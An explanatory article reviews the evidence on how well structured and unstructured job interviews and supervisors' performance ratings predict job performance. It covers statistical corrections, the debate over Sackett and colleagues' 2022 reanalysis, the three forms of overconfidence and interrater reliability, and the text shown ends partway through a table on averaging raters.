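# Overconfidence in job interviews and performance reviews: the validity evidence and its bearing on AI evaluation

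## How the accuracy of interviews and performance reviews is measured

Employers judge people mainly by interviewing candidates before hiring them and having supervisors rate employees' work afterwards. Industrial and organisational psychologists have tested both methods for about a century. Their results also bear on claims about artificial intelligence, because developers test AI systems in similar ways, using exams, conversations, sample tasks and expert ratings.

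The two main forms of interview are unstructured and structured. In an unstructured interview, the interviewer chooses the questions as the conversation goes and forms an overall impression, so two candidates for the same job may answer different questions. In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, often of the "tell me about a time when" kind, and the interviewer scores each answer on a fixed scale. Planet Money's *How To Make Job Interviews Less Horrible* (2021) describes a structured process at Google, in which several people interview each candidate separately and grade specific qualities, such as cognitive ability and leadership, on a scale set in advance. A hiring committee meets only after all the grades are in.

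An interviewer predicts how someone will work in a job they have not yet started. In a performance review, a supervisor usually judges the work an employee has already done and records that judgement as a score, called a performance rating. To check an interviewer's prediction, researchers need a later measure of success, which psychologists call the criterion. Researchers can use sales figures or staff turnover, but most jobs produce no simple count of good work. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* reports that supervisors' ratings are the most common measure of job performance in research. Most studies of interviews therefore compare one human judgement with another, and when the two disagree, either the interviewer or the supervisor may be wrong.

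*Criterion Theory and Development* (2024), a teaching module from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), distinguishes deficiency, where a criterion omits something that matters, from contamination, where it includes something irrelevant. A rating that ignores the help an employee gives to colleagues is deficient. In the module's example of contamination, a supervisor learns that an employee got a top test score and then rates that employee's decisions more highly. A supervisor's liking for an employee or prior expectations about the employee's qualifications can also distort the rating.

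### Validity and its corrections

Validity here means the correlation between an assessment, such as an interview, and a criterion, such as later performance ratings. A correlation of 0 means that interview scores have no relation to later ratings, and 1 means that an employer could predict every rating exactly from the interview. The correlation in researchers' data, called the observed validity, is usually lower than the figure an employer would want to know, for two reasons that researchers try to correct for.

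Supervisors' ratings contain error, which researchers can estimate from interrater reliability, the correlation between two supervisors' independent ratings of the same employees. They could instead check whether one supervisor's scores for punctuality, initiative and other qualities agree with each other. These scores usually do, but their agreement reveals little because the same person's bias affects them all. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) recommends interrater reliability because the main source of error is the idiosyncratic view of one rater.

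Suppose each rating consists of the employee's real performance plus random error. The error has no connection with the interview, so it only blurs the relation between interview and performance. The amount of blurring depends on how closely ratings track real performance, and under these assumptions that correlation equals the square root of the interrater reliability. Dividing by it removes the blur:

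corrected validity = observed validity / √(reliability of the criterion)

With an observed validity of 0.30 and a rating reliability of 0.60, the corrected validity is 0.30/0.77, or 0.39. With a reliability of 0.50, it rises to 0.42. Because less reliable ratings produce a larger correction, Sackett and colleagues warn against choosing the lower of two reliability estimates to be cautious, since this produces a higher estimate of validity. The formula rightly does not correct for errors in the interview, since an employer has to decide on the basis of the interview as it is.

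The correction only deals with random error. If a manager interviewed a candidate, liked her, hired her and now rates her work, the same liking may have raised both scores. If so, the observed correlation is already too high, and dividing it by a number below 1 raises it further. The formula also doesn't correct for a deficient criterion, because two supervisors can agree perfectly while both overlook the same part of the job.

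The other reason is range restriction. A firm that hires only people who interviewed well never sees how the rest would have worked. Among those it did hire, interview scores lie close together, and small differences in score have less chance to show up as differences in performance. The usual correction compares the spread of scores among applicants with the spread among employees. If U is the ratio of the two standard deviations, and the firm hired on the interview score alone, the estimate for the full applicant pool is

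rU / √(1 + r²(U² − 1))

An r of 0.30 and a U of 1.5 give a corrected correlation of 0.43. But firms almost never hire on a single score, and other selection processes require different formulas. The right correction also depends on the study's design. In a predictive study, researchers assess applicants and collect ratings of their work later. In a concurrent study, they assess people who already hold the job. If the interview being studied played no part in hiring those people, their scores will usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, and a large correction will make the correlation too high. Sackett and colleagues advise making no correction without a credible estimate of the spread of applicants' scores, and accepting that the result is probably a little low.

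An employer usually knows other things about a candidate, so even a corrected validity is not enough to judge whether an interview is worth holding. The employer also needs the interview's incremental validity, which is the accuracy that an assessment adds to what is already known. Sackett and colleagues give an example with six predictors, including a structured interview and a test of cognitive ability. All six together have a validity of 0.61. Without the ability test the figure is 0.56, so the test adds 0.05, although on its own it correlates at about 0.31 with performance. The other five predictors already supplied most of the information it could add. An interview can be redundant in the same way if the interviewer's rating mostly reflects what they have read in the application.

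### From a correlation to a choice between candidates

Few managers have a feel for what a correlation of 0.2 or 0.4 means in practice. *Common language effect size for correlations* (Liu, Carlson and Kelley, 2019) attributes this to the definition of a correlation as an average of products of standardised scores, which corresponds to nothing in daily life. *Generalizing the Common Language Effect Size Indicator to Bivariate Normal Correlations* (Dunlap, 1994) converts a correlation into the probability that, of two people picked at random, the one who scores higher on one measure also scores higher on the other.

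If both measures follow a normal distribution, the answer depends only on the correlation r:

chance that the better-scored candidate is the better performer = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

The formula can be derived geometrically. Across pairs of candidates, the gap in interview score and the gap in performance have the same correlation, r, as interview score and performance themselves. After rescaling, each pair is a point on a plane, and the points are scattered evenly in all directions around the centre. One line through the centre separates the pairs in which the first candidate interviewed better from those in which the second did, and another line does the same for performance. The angle between the lines is arccos(r). The better interviewee is the worse performer only when the point falls in the wedge formed by that angle or in its mirror image. Together these wedges make up arccos(r)/π of the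 circle, and subtracting this share from 1 gives the formula.

At a correlation of 0, the better-scored candidate is the better performer 50% of the time, no better than a coin toss. Sackett and colleagues put the average corrected validity at 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones. The arcsine of 0.19 is 0.191. Dividing that by π gives 0.061, and adding 0.5 gives about 56% for unstructured interviews. The same calculation gives about 64% for structured ones. The table also lists other values, most of them from *CL*, a statistics handout from East Carolina University.

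| Correlation | Chance that the better-scored of two candidates is the better performer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.19 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 60% |
| 0.42 | 64% |
| 0.50 | 67% |
| 0.70 | 75% |
| 0.90 | 86% |

The handout also uses the heights of fathers and sons, which correlate at about 0.40 in Karl Pearson's data from 1896. At that correlation, if Joe is taller than Sam, there is a 63% chance that Joe's son is taller than Sam's. A structured interview of average quality predicts job performance about as well as a father's height predicts his son's.

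*Noise*, a book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein that Planet Money quotes, also converts correlations into probabilities. It puts the chance that the candidate who did better in the interview is the better candidate at 56% to 61%. Inverting the formula gives correlations of about 0.19 to 0.34.

These percentages are averages over all possible pairs of candidates, including many pairs with almost the same score. The higher scorer is more likely to be the better performer when the gap is wide. If two candidates score two standard deviations apart, that chance is 74% at a correlation of 0.42 and 61% at a correlation of 0.19. An employer is also more likely to succeed in finding someone above average than someone outstanding. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with two American tests that correlate at 0.77, a college entrance exam and a military aptitude test. Someone who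 scores above 22 on the entrance exam, slightly better than the national average, has an 83% chance of scoring in the top half on the aptitude test but only a 43% chance of scoring in the top fifth.

### Three forms of overconfidence

A hit rate of 56% describes a method's accuracy but doesn't show whether the people who use the method trust it too much. Overconfidence is confidence in one's judgements that exceeds their accuracy. Moore and Healy found in *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had used the word for three different things.

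Overestimation is thinking that one did better than one did, as when a student believes she got five out of ten quiz questions right but got three. Overplacement is an exaggerated belief that one is better than others, as when a student thinks he came top of the class but half the class beat him. Overprecision is excessive certainty that one's beliefs are accurate. To test for it, researchers ask people for a range that they are 90% sure contains a certain number, such as the length of the Nile. These ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. The counterpart in hiring would be a manager who predicts a range for each candidate's future rating, such as 4.0 to 4.5, and is 90% sure of each range but wrong for about half the candidates.

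Overestimation and overplacement tend to move in opposite directions, so the three kinds of overconfidence should not be treated as one trait. On hard tasks, people overestimate their own results but believe they did worse than others. On easy tasks, they underestimate their results but believe they did better. Moore and Healy explain this without appealing to vanity. People know their own performance imperfectly, so their estimates stay close to what they expected beforehand. They know even less about other people's performance, so those estimates stay even closer. For example, if everyone expects to score 5 on a quiz and everyone scores 2, a typical participant might guess 3 for herself and 4 for the others, so she overestimates her score and underplaces herself.

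Picking the better of two candidates from a conversation is hard, and interviewers get it right only slightly more than half the time. On this theory, an interviewer could greatly overestimate how often he chooses well and still think his colleagues choose better. A survey that asks managers how they compare with other interviewers would therefore be poor evidence of whether they trust interviews too much.

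The other two forms, overestimation and overprecision, are harder to tell apart in hiring. Moore and Healy point out that when a judge has only two options, being too sure of having picked the right one is both at once. For example, a manager who is 80% sure of having chosen the better of two finalists, using a method that is right 56% of the time, shows both.

### Checking confidence against results

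The standard way to test confidence is to measure calibration. A researcher collects predictions with stated probabilities, groups those with similar probabilities, and counts how many in each group came true. An interviewer who makes 100 choices with 80% confidence is well calibrated if 80 prove right. If only 56 do, the interviewer is overconfident by 24 percentage points.

Moore, Swift and colleagues (2017), in *Confidence Calibration in a Multiyear Geopolitical Forecasting Competition*, ran this test on an unusually large scale. Over three years, 2,860 volunteers made 494,552 forecasts on 344 questions about world events, such as who would win an election in Taiwan. For each forecast, the researchers recorded the outcome the forecaster thought most likely and the probability they gave it. On average the forecasters were 65.4% sure and right 63.3% of the time, a gap of about two points.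 The gap was much wider at the top of the scale, where forecasts made with complete certainty, 7.8% of the total, came true only 84% of the time. Although the forecasters slightly overestimated their accuracy, they ranked themselves below their peers, which shows that one form of overconfidence can occur without another. Asked in the second year to place themselves in one of five equal bands of expertise, they chose 2.44 on average, where an unbiased group would average 3.

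Good calibration alone does not make a judge useful. Moore and colleagues imagine a city where it rains on half of all days and a forecaster who puts the chance of rain at 50% every morning. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but worthless, because they never separate wet days from dry ones. Similarly, an interviewer who gave every finalist even odds would not help an employer choose between them.

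Whether a method is weak and whether its users overrate it are separate questions, though critics of interviews often combine them. In the forecasting data, the forecasters were right less than two thirds of the time across all questions, but they knew roughly how often they would be wrong. Their most certain forecasts were far more accurate and also far more overconfident. Similarly, a manager who uses an unstructured interview and puts the odds of a good choice at 56% is judging a weak method realistically. A manager with a much better method is still overconfident if they claim never to be wrong.

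Validity studies provide evidence for the first claim by comparing scores with later performance, which requires no information about what anyone believed. Evidence for the second claim must also include a record of what people believed, which can be a stated probability, an estimate of their own hit rate, or a choice that makes sense only if the interview is more accurate than it is. Such records are scarce in ordinary hiring because managers rarely write down a probability and rejected candidates go to work elsewhere.

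## Studies correlating interview scores with job performance

In a validation study, researchers estimate an interview's validity by correlating a group's interview scores with supervisors' ratings of the same people. Single studies are usually too small to estimate the correlation precisely. *Moving forward indirectly* (Huffcutt, Culbertson and Weyhrauch, 2014) pooled studies that had about 80 participants on average. With 80 people, a true correlation of 0.20 can come out anywhere from about zero to 0.40 by chance. Researchers therefore combine many studies in a meta-analysis, which averages their correlations and gives larger studies more weight.

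Concurrent studies assess current staff, so they are quicker than predictive studies, which follow applicants into the job. Concurrent studies make up 74% of the 2014 collection, and Sackett and colleagues estimate that they make up about 80% of studies across all kinds of selection methods.

Current staff differ from applicants in ways that could raise or lower the correlation. They have less reason to exaggerate or try hard in the interview, because no job is at stake, and they have had time to learn the work. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, a 2022 reanalysis of the field by Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, lists these differences as unresolved but still treats studies of current staff and studies of applicants as estimating the same quantity. With interviews in particular, the same event may affect both the interview score and the performance rating.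 An employee who describes how she dealt with an angry customer may pick an episode that her supervisor also remembers when rating her, whereas an applicant's story comes from another job.

Predictive studies also differ in how they use the interview scores, which affects the figures below. In some, the employer uses the scores to decide whom to hire, so the low scorers never receive a performance rating. In others, the researchers withhold the scores from the employer until the ratings are in.

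### How hiring shrinks a correlation

Suppose that interview scores correlate at 0.40 with performance among all applicants, and that an employer hires the 10% with the highest scores. If scores follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation among the people hired is only 0.41 times as large as among applicants. Calling this ratio u, the correlation among the people hired is

ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

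The numerator is 0.40 × 0.41 = 0.164 and the denominator is 0.93, so the correlation is 0.18. The interview is as accurate as before, but a researcher who sees only the new staff would think it nearly useless. If the employer hired the top half instead, u would be 0.60 and the correlation would be 0.25. The correction for range restriction reverses this calculation, using U = 1/u.

Hiring narrows the spread of interview scores much less if the employer selected people on some other basis. Suppose a firm hired the top 10% on an ability test, and researchers later interview its staff. If test and interview scores correlate at 0.50, the test accounts for a quarter of the variance in interview scores. Hiring removes 83% of that quarter and leaves the rest unchanged, so the variance falls by 21% and the standard deviation by 11%. At a correlation of 0.30, the standard deviation falls by 4%. Random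 error in the interview scores makes these reductions smaller still. Sackett and colleagues searched for correlations between different kinds of selection method and found none much above 0.50.

### From 0.38 to 0.19

For about 25 years, the standard validity figures came from *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998), which reviewed 19 ways of choosing staff and had been cited more than 6,500 times by 2023. It gave a corrected validity of 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones, so unstructured interviews looked reasonably useful.

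Both numbers came from *The Validity of Employment Interviews* (McDaniel, Whetzel and colleagues, 1994), which gathered 245 correlations covering 86,311 people. Schmidt and Hunter used only the correlations with ratings that supervisors had made specially for research. That left 36 correlations for structured interviews and 9 for unstructured ones, the latter covering only 531 people. In the full sample, the corrected figures were lower, at 0.44 for structured interviews and 0.33 for unstructured ones.

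The observed averages were 0.28 and 0.21. Correcting for unreliable ratings raised them to 0.37 and 0.27, and correcting for range restriction raised them again to 0.51 and 0.38. The second correction depends on U, which McDaniel and colleagues could calculate for only 14 of their 245 studies. They applied the mean of those 14 values, 1.47, to every study.

Sackett and colleagues challenged that last step in 2022. Calculating U requires knowing how widely applicants' scores varied, and only studies of applicants contain that information. The 14 studies were therefore predictive, a design in which range restriction can be severe. Most validation studies are concurrent and have little restriction to correct.

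A made-up example shows how large the resulting error can be. An interview has a true validity of 0.40, and 100 studies measure it using ratings with no errors. Eighty of the studies are concurrent and have no range restriction, so their correlation is 0.40. The other 20 are predictive, and the employer hired only the top half of applicants by interview score, so their correlation is 0.25. The average across all 100 is 0.37. The only available U, 1.67, comes from the predictive studies, and applying it to the average gives 0.55. Correcting only the 20 predictive studies raises their correlation to 0.40, which makes the overall average equal to the true validity.

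Sackett and colleagues admit they used the flawed procedure themselves and taught it to their students. In SIOP's *Is cognitive ability the best predictor of job performance*, Sackett calls the 2022 paper the most important of his career.

Their new interview estimates combine the 1994 data with Huffcutt and colleagues' 2014 data, which include few of the same studies. The table shows the 2014 data under both sets of corrections.

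| Step | Calculated by | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed average | Huffcutt and colleagues | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Correction for unreliable ratings, assuming a reliability of 0.52 | Huffcutt and colleagues | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| Correction of all studies for range restriction | Huffcutt and colleagues | 0.70 | 0.36 |
| Fresh start from the observed average, assuming a reliability of 0.60 | Sackett and colleagues | 0.46 | 0.17 |
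| Range restriction correction for predictive studies only | Sackett and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.18 |

The increase to 0.70 and 0.36 depends on a guess about how employers in the concurrent studies had hired their staff. Huffcutt and colleagues assumed that every employer had used an ability test to select the top half of applicants, interviewed them, and hired the best 10% of those interviewed, or 5% of all applicants. For the predictive studies they used a measured U of 1.63, which corresponds to hiring about half of applicants. Sackett and colleagues saw no reason why employers would be ten times as selective in exactly the studies that lack data on selectivity. They kept the 1.63 for the predictive studies and left the concurrent ones uncorrected.

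In the last row of the table, the structured figure falls from 0.46 to 0.45, even though a correction for range restriction can only raise a correlation. If predictive and concurrent studies had started from the same average, the method would have produced about 0.51 and 0.20. Sackett and colleagues may have started from separate, unreported averages for the two groups, but that would explain only part of the gap.

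Weighting each data set by its number of participants gave a correlation with job performance of 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones. Using 0.51 and 0.20 in the same calculation would give about 0.46 and 0.21.

The range restriction correction explains only part of the halving of the unstructured figure, although Sackett and colleagues attribute the halving to it. Without that correction, the 1994 data give 0.27, which accounts for 0.11 of the fall. The remaining 0.08 comes from adding the 2014 collection, in which unstructured interviews had an observed validity of 0.13, compared with 0.21 in the 1994 data. For structured interviews, adding the newer data raises the estimate from 0.37 to 0.42.

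### The critics' case

Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, disputed the claim that concurrent studies have little range restriction. On their reading, the claim holds unless the original hiring process correlates at about 0.90 with the assessment under study and the employer hires 30% of applicants or fewer. They argued that a correlation of 0.90 is not implausible and that several studies report hiring rates that low. They also argued that the formula Sackett et al. used in their checks understates how much range restriction lowers validity.

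This objection may apply most strongly to interviews. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* (Kulikowski, 2023) points out that nearly all hiring includes some form of interview. Kulikowski uses the point to defend ability tests, but it bears even more directly on interviews. The staff who take a new structured interview in a concurrent study have probably already passed an older, looser one. If both reward the same qualities, such as fluency, the employer has already rejected many of the people who would have scored badly on the new one.

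Sackett and colleagues accept that range restriction can be large when researchers study a new version of a method the employer already used, such as an interview. They doubt that most of the data come from such studies. By their calculation, the old and new methods would have to correlate at about 0.70 or more for the restriction to be large. Nobody in this exchange reports how strongly an employer's usual interview correlates with a new structured one, although that number would do much to settle the question for interviews.

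Replying to Oh and colleagues in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023) say they favour a correction wherever researchers have the necessary information. They object to borrowing a number from other studies when that information is missing, as it usually is in a meta-analysis. Other critics replied that an estimate known to be too low is still biased, and that researchers should aim for the most accurate figure. Morris (2023), reviewing meta-analytic methods, warns that researchers often adjust results without enough evidence that their data fit the assumptions of the adjustment. The warning applies to both sides, since leaving concurrent studies uncorrected assumes a U of 1.

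A 1984 meta-analysis by Schmitt and colleagues bears on the assumption. Several critics cited its finding that observed validities were roughly equal in concurrent and predictive studies. Sackett, Berry and colleagues point out in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"* that the sentence their critics quoted goes on to report lower validity in predictive studies where the employer had used the scores for hiring. For ability tests, the average validities were 0.34 in concurrent studies, 0.30 in predictive studies where the employer ignored the scores, and 0.26 where the employer used them. The 2022 argument predicts this order, but the gap is modest. If range restriction alone explained the difference between 0.34 and 0.26, U would be about 1.34, less than the 1.47 that McDaniel and colleagues applied to interviews.

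University admissions provide a second check because colleges hold scores for both applicants and students. In a study reported by Sackett and colleagues, 174 American colleges and universities offered places to an average of 62% of applicants. If they had chosen on the SAT entrance exam alone, U would have been 1.54. It was actually 1.2 because admissions officers also considered other things. Employers do too, so a low hiring rate is weak evidence that the range of any one score is severely restricted.

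The dispute matters less in practice than its tone suggests. Sackett and colleagues recalculated their estimates using assumptions much more favorable to the critics, in which every employer hired only 5% of applicants and chose them by a method that correlated at 0.50 with the interview. The estimates rose to 0.45 for structured interviews and 0.21 for unstructured ones. Also assuming less reliable performance ratings raised them to 0.48 and 0.22. At 0.22, an interviewer using an unstructured interview to choose between two random candidates would pick the better performer 57% of the time. The 1998 estimate of 0.38 for unstructured interviews implies 62%, so an employer who believes the critics would still choose the worse candidate more than a third of the time.

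Oh, Postlethwaite and Schmidt (2012) reanalysed the 1994 data, correcting for indirect range restriction and publication bias (the tendency of weak results to stay unpublished), and found unstructured interviews about as valid as structured ones. This may be partly because, for a given amount of restriction, the indirect correction raises validity more when scores contain more random error, and unstructured interview scores contain a lot. The correction is sound if the estimate of restriction is right, but if the estimate is too high, it overstates the validity of the noisiest method most. The 1994 estimate of restriction came from 14 studies, and the observed validities in the 2014 collection, 0.36 for structured interviews and 0.13 for unstructured ones, are hard to reconcile with equal validity.

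Later work has not replaced the overall validity figures of 0.42 and 0.19. *Operational validity/correlation coefficients are still valid for evaluating selection procedure effectiveness* (Oh and Le, 2024) defends the corrected correlation as a way to judge selection methods. *Evaluating interview criterion-related validity for distinct constructs* (Wingate, Bourdage and Steel, 2025) is a meta-analysis of how well interviews assess separate qualities linked to task performance and to contextual performance, such as helping colleagues. It does not directly revise either figure because it examines validity for separate qualities rather than overall validity.

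The small number of studies is another reason to doubt these estimates. Kulikowski notes that the estimate for structured interviews is based on 105 studies and 7,864 people, compared with almost 89,000 people for ability tests. The estimate for unstructured interviews, 0.19, is based on only 32 studies and 3,125 people. By a rough calculation that accounts for how much those studies' results vary, its margin of error is about 0.07 either way.

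### Differences between employers

An employer cannot assume that its own interviews have average validity. After removing the variation expected from chance and differences in measurement error, Sackett and colleagues found a standard deviation between settings of 0.16 for unstructured interviews, around a mean validity of 0.19, and 0.19 for structured interviews, around a mean of 0.42. If validities are normally distributed, 90% of settings have a validity above about zero for unstructured interviews (0.19 − 1.28 × 0.16) and above 0.18 for structured ones. The corresponding upper limit for structured interviews is 0.66, so Sackett and colleagues suggest thinking of their validity as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24.

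A structured interview near the bottom of its range predicts job performance about as well as the average unstructured one. If validity is normally distributed across settings, an unstructured interview in one randomly chosen setting would predict performance better than a structured interview in another about 18% of the time. In about 12% of settings, the unstructured interview would have zero or slightly negative validity. Some of this variation may come from uncorrected differences in range restriction between studies.

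In their 2023 commentary *Structured interviews*, Huffcutt and Murphy welcome the high average but point out the variation around it. Sackett and colleagues suggest that results may vary because employers put different amounts of care into designing assessments, jobs differ, and supervisors in different studies may have rated different things as overall performance. The label "structured" is also imprecise. Kulikowski imagines a manager who hears that structured interviews work and wonders whether asking some random questions in a fixed order would be enough, and he thinks it probably would not.

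### Which parts of structure help

In the dissertation *An empirical investigation of the relationship between multidimensional degree of structure and the validity of the employment interview*, Huffcutt (1992) separated interview structure into its elements and compared studies that had more or less of each. Standardising the questions was consistently associated with higher validity, probably because when candidates answer different questions, their scores partly reflect how hard the questions were.

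More standardised scoring helped only up to a point. Interviewers predicted job performance best when they rated each candidate on several specified criteria, and less well when they gave a single overall rating or rated every answer separately. A single answer is a small and noisy sample of what someone can do, which may be why ratings that draw on several answers predict better. Google's grades for specific qualities, such as leadership, resemble ratings on several criteria.

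Huffcutt also found higher validity when ratings were combined by a fixed rule, such as an average, rather than by the interviewers' judgement. A rule gives each quality the same weight for every candidate, whereas an interviewer may excuse poor planning in one person and reject another for it. Validity was also higher when the same interviewer or panel saw all the applicants. If a lenient manager interviews half of them and a strict manager interviews the rest, some candidates score higher just because of who interviewed them.

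Consistency is only part of the explanation, because structured interviews also tend to cover different content. Hough and Oswald (2023), in *Revisiting predictor–criterion construct congruence*, attribute higher validities to a closer match between what an assessment measures and what it is meant to predict, and cite the gap between 0.42 and 0.19 as an example. An employer has to work out what the job requires before writing the same job-related questions for everyone, whereas an interviewer in a free conversation may spend the time on hobbies or a shared home town.

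These comparisons between studies cannot fully separate the effect of interview structure from the effects of other practices at the employers who use it. A firm that writes standard questions may also train its interviewers better and define good performance more clearly for its supervisors. The elements of structure also tend to occur together, so the studies are better evidence for their combined effect than for the effect of any one element.

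### Interviews compared with other methods

The 2022 reanalysis also lowered the estimates for most other selection methods. The table gives the corrected validities, along with the value that validity should exceed in 90% of settings.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
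| Biographical questionnaire, scored by what has predicted performance | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

The estimate for work samples, in which candidates perform tasks taken from the job, fell the most. The old figure of 0.54 came from a review written before researchers in the field used meta-analysis. The new figure is based on 54 studies, all but one of them concurrent, in which the average observed correlation was 0.26. The estimate for cognitive ability tests may fall further. Sackett and colleagues cite a newer meta-analysis of 113 studies from this century, in which the estimate is 0.23.

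The four methods at the top of the table all draw on the content or record of a particular kind of work. They predict job performance better on average than tests of general traits, but they are not always practical. An employer cannot give a welding test to people it intends to train as welders, and face-to-face structured interviews take too long for thousands of applicants. An employer who wants to avoid a bad result might prefer the biographical questionnaire to the structured interview because its lower bound is higher, although its average is slightly lower.

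Three correlations are enough to work out an interview's incremental validity over a single test. If an employer has an ability test with validity a and adds an interview with validity b, and the two correlate at c, the best weighted combination has a validity of

√((a² + b² − 2abc) / (1 − c²))

Sackett and colleagues quote earlier estimates that ability correlates at 0.30 with structured interviews and 0.38 with unstructured ones. The ability test alone has a validity of 0.31. Adding a structured interview raises the combined validity to 0.46, while adding an unstructured one raises it only to 0.32. On these averages, an employer who already has ability scores gains almost nothing from an unstructured interview, even though the interview has some validity on its own. The calculation also assumes that the employer gives the interview its proper weight, which is small for an unstructured interview.

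Murphy, in *Interpreting validity evidence*, urges the field to stop treating such comparisons as a contest, and Sackett and colleagues agree. The rankings compare different sets of studies, in which supervisors may have judged different aspects of the work. In separate meta-analyses, ability tests had a corrected validity of 0.51 and assessment centres, where trained observers watch candidates do simulated work, had 0.37. But the studies of ability tests had almost entirely measured performance on core tasks, while those of assessment centres had used broader measures. Sackett and colleagues describe a later analysis of studies in which the same people took both assessments, and both were compared with the same performance ratings. There the order reversed, with 0.44 for assessment centres and 0.22 for ability tests.

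## Studies of whether performance reviews measure performance

Employers use supervisors' ratings to set pay and decide whom to promote, and most validation studies use them as the measure of job performance. Few jobs offer a better record to check a rating against, so researchers test whether two supervisors agree about the same employee, whether ratings match other evidence such as sales, and whether highly rated employees go on to do well.

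### How closely supervisors agree

Two supervisors who rate the same employees agree only moderately. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, put the average interrater reliability of overall ratings at 0.52, and researchers relied on that figure for decades. At that level, two supervisors would place two randomly chosen employees in the same order 67% of the time. When one supervisor rated the same people twice, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.81, so most of the disagreement between supervisors comes from lasting differences between them rather than from passing moods.

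More than two thirds of the people in the sample that produced the 0.52 figure came from a single study, published by Rothstein in 1990, of 9,975 supervisors at 79 organisations. Each supervisor's direct manager gave one rating, and someone else in a good position to judge gave the other. Newer research suggests that studying supervisors and pairing these two kinds of rater both lowered the figure.

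*An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings*, published in 2024, pooled 132 samples and weighted them so that no large study could dominate. The average interrater reliability was 0.65. At that level, two supervisors would rank a random pair of employees the same way 73% of the time. Reliability was lower for managers (0.57) than for other staff (0.68), perhaps because a manager's work is harder to observe. Because of that gap, the paper recommends using a figure specific to the job or employer rather than any overall average.

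Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, objected that many studies compare a direct supervisor with a more senior leader, who may know the employee's work only indirectly. In only 22 samples did both raters supervise the employee directly, and the average interrater reliability in those was also 0.65. Few employees have two direct supervisors, so these samples may not represent ordinary workplaces.

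Agreement also depends on why supervisors are rating. In a collection of more than 200 samples, average agreement was 0.61 when researchers had asked for the ratings and 0.45 when employers had collected them for purposes such as pay and promotion. Speer and colleagues found a smaller gap among direct supervisors, with 0.67 for research ratings and 0.60 for employers' ratings. Managers have little reason to distort confidential ratings for a researcher, but they may want to reward loyalty or avoid an argument when their scores decide a bonus. The higher figures therefore suit validation studies, which mostly use ratings made for research. Annual reviews are probably less reliable.

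### Error or different views of the work

Psychologists disagree about what these correlations mean. Researchers usually treat two supervisors like two versions of the same exam and count any difference between their ratings as error. Murphy and DeShon (2000), in *Interrater correlations do not estimate the reliability of job performance ratings*, rejected the comparison because supervisors differ in systematic ways. For example, one supervisor may see an employee with clients while another sees her organise deliveries. If she is better with clients, the two ratings can differ and both be right. Supervisors can also agree for bad reasons, such as having heard the same gossip. The correlation between their ratings can therefore be lower or higher than the true reliability.

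Schmidt, Viswesvaran and Ones defended the exam model. They also argued that reliability and validity are distinct, and that a measurement model has little to do with how raters arrive at their scores. Murphy and DeShon replied in *Progress in psychometrics* (2000) that their field had moved past all three positions. They favoured generalisability theory, which divides the variance in ratings among several sources and lets the researcher decide which of them count as error for a given purpose.

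An employee whose bonus would change if another supervisor filled in the form has a legitimate complaint, whatever the cause of the disagreement. But a researcher correcting a validity figure for error needs to know the cause, because the correction is too large if some of the disagreement reflects real information about the employee's performance.

Some evidence suggests that supervisors disagree partly because they have seen too little of the work, or different parts of it. Rothstein found that agreement rose with the number of months a rater had known the employee, most steeply in the first year. But when she adjusted for how widely the ratings varied, time explained little or none of the remaining difference in agreement. One possible reason is that supervisors who barely know their staff give nearly everyone a similar score, which leaves few differences between employees for two supervisors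 to agree on.

Agreement is much higher when two people watch the same work at the same time. In *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues cite a provisional estimate of about 0.80 for such studies. The studies come from fields such as health care and occupational safety, where raters may also have clearer standards to apply.

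Jackson and colleagues then tried to estimate how much of the disagreement reflects real differences in performance. They analysed supervisors' ratings of two groups of British managers, 392 in one and 342 in the other. When they counted all differences between raters as error, the reliability of the overall scores was 0.50 and 0.49. Research on assessment centres suggested that 34% to 38% of the variance in ratings there reflects real differences in how people perform from one exercise to the next. Treating the same share of the systematic differences between supervisors as real raised the reliabilities to at most 0.69 and 0.66. Applying that share to supervisors is little better than a guess, because assessment centres use exercises designed to differ from one another. But the calculation shows that a modest amount of real information in the disagreement would raise the reliability a lot.

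### Averaging several raters

An employer can make ratings more reliable by averaging several of them. Suppose each rating has a variance of 1 and two raters correlate at ρ. Then ρ is the variance the raters share, and 1 − ρ is the part peculiar to each rater. Averaging k ratings leaves the shared part unchanged and divides the variance of the peculiar part by k, because one rater's harshness tends to offset another's generosity. The reliability of the average is the shared variance divided by the total:

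reliability of the average = ρ / (ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 1.04/1.52, or 0.68, for two raters when the reliability of a single rater is 0.52. The table shows the results for three single-rater reliabilities.

| Number of raters | Starting at 0.45 | Starting at 0.52 | Starting at 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
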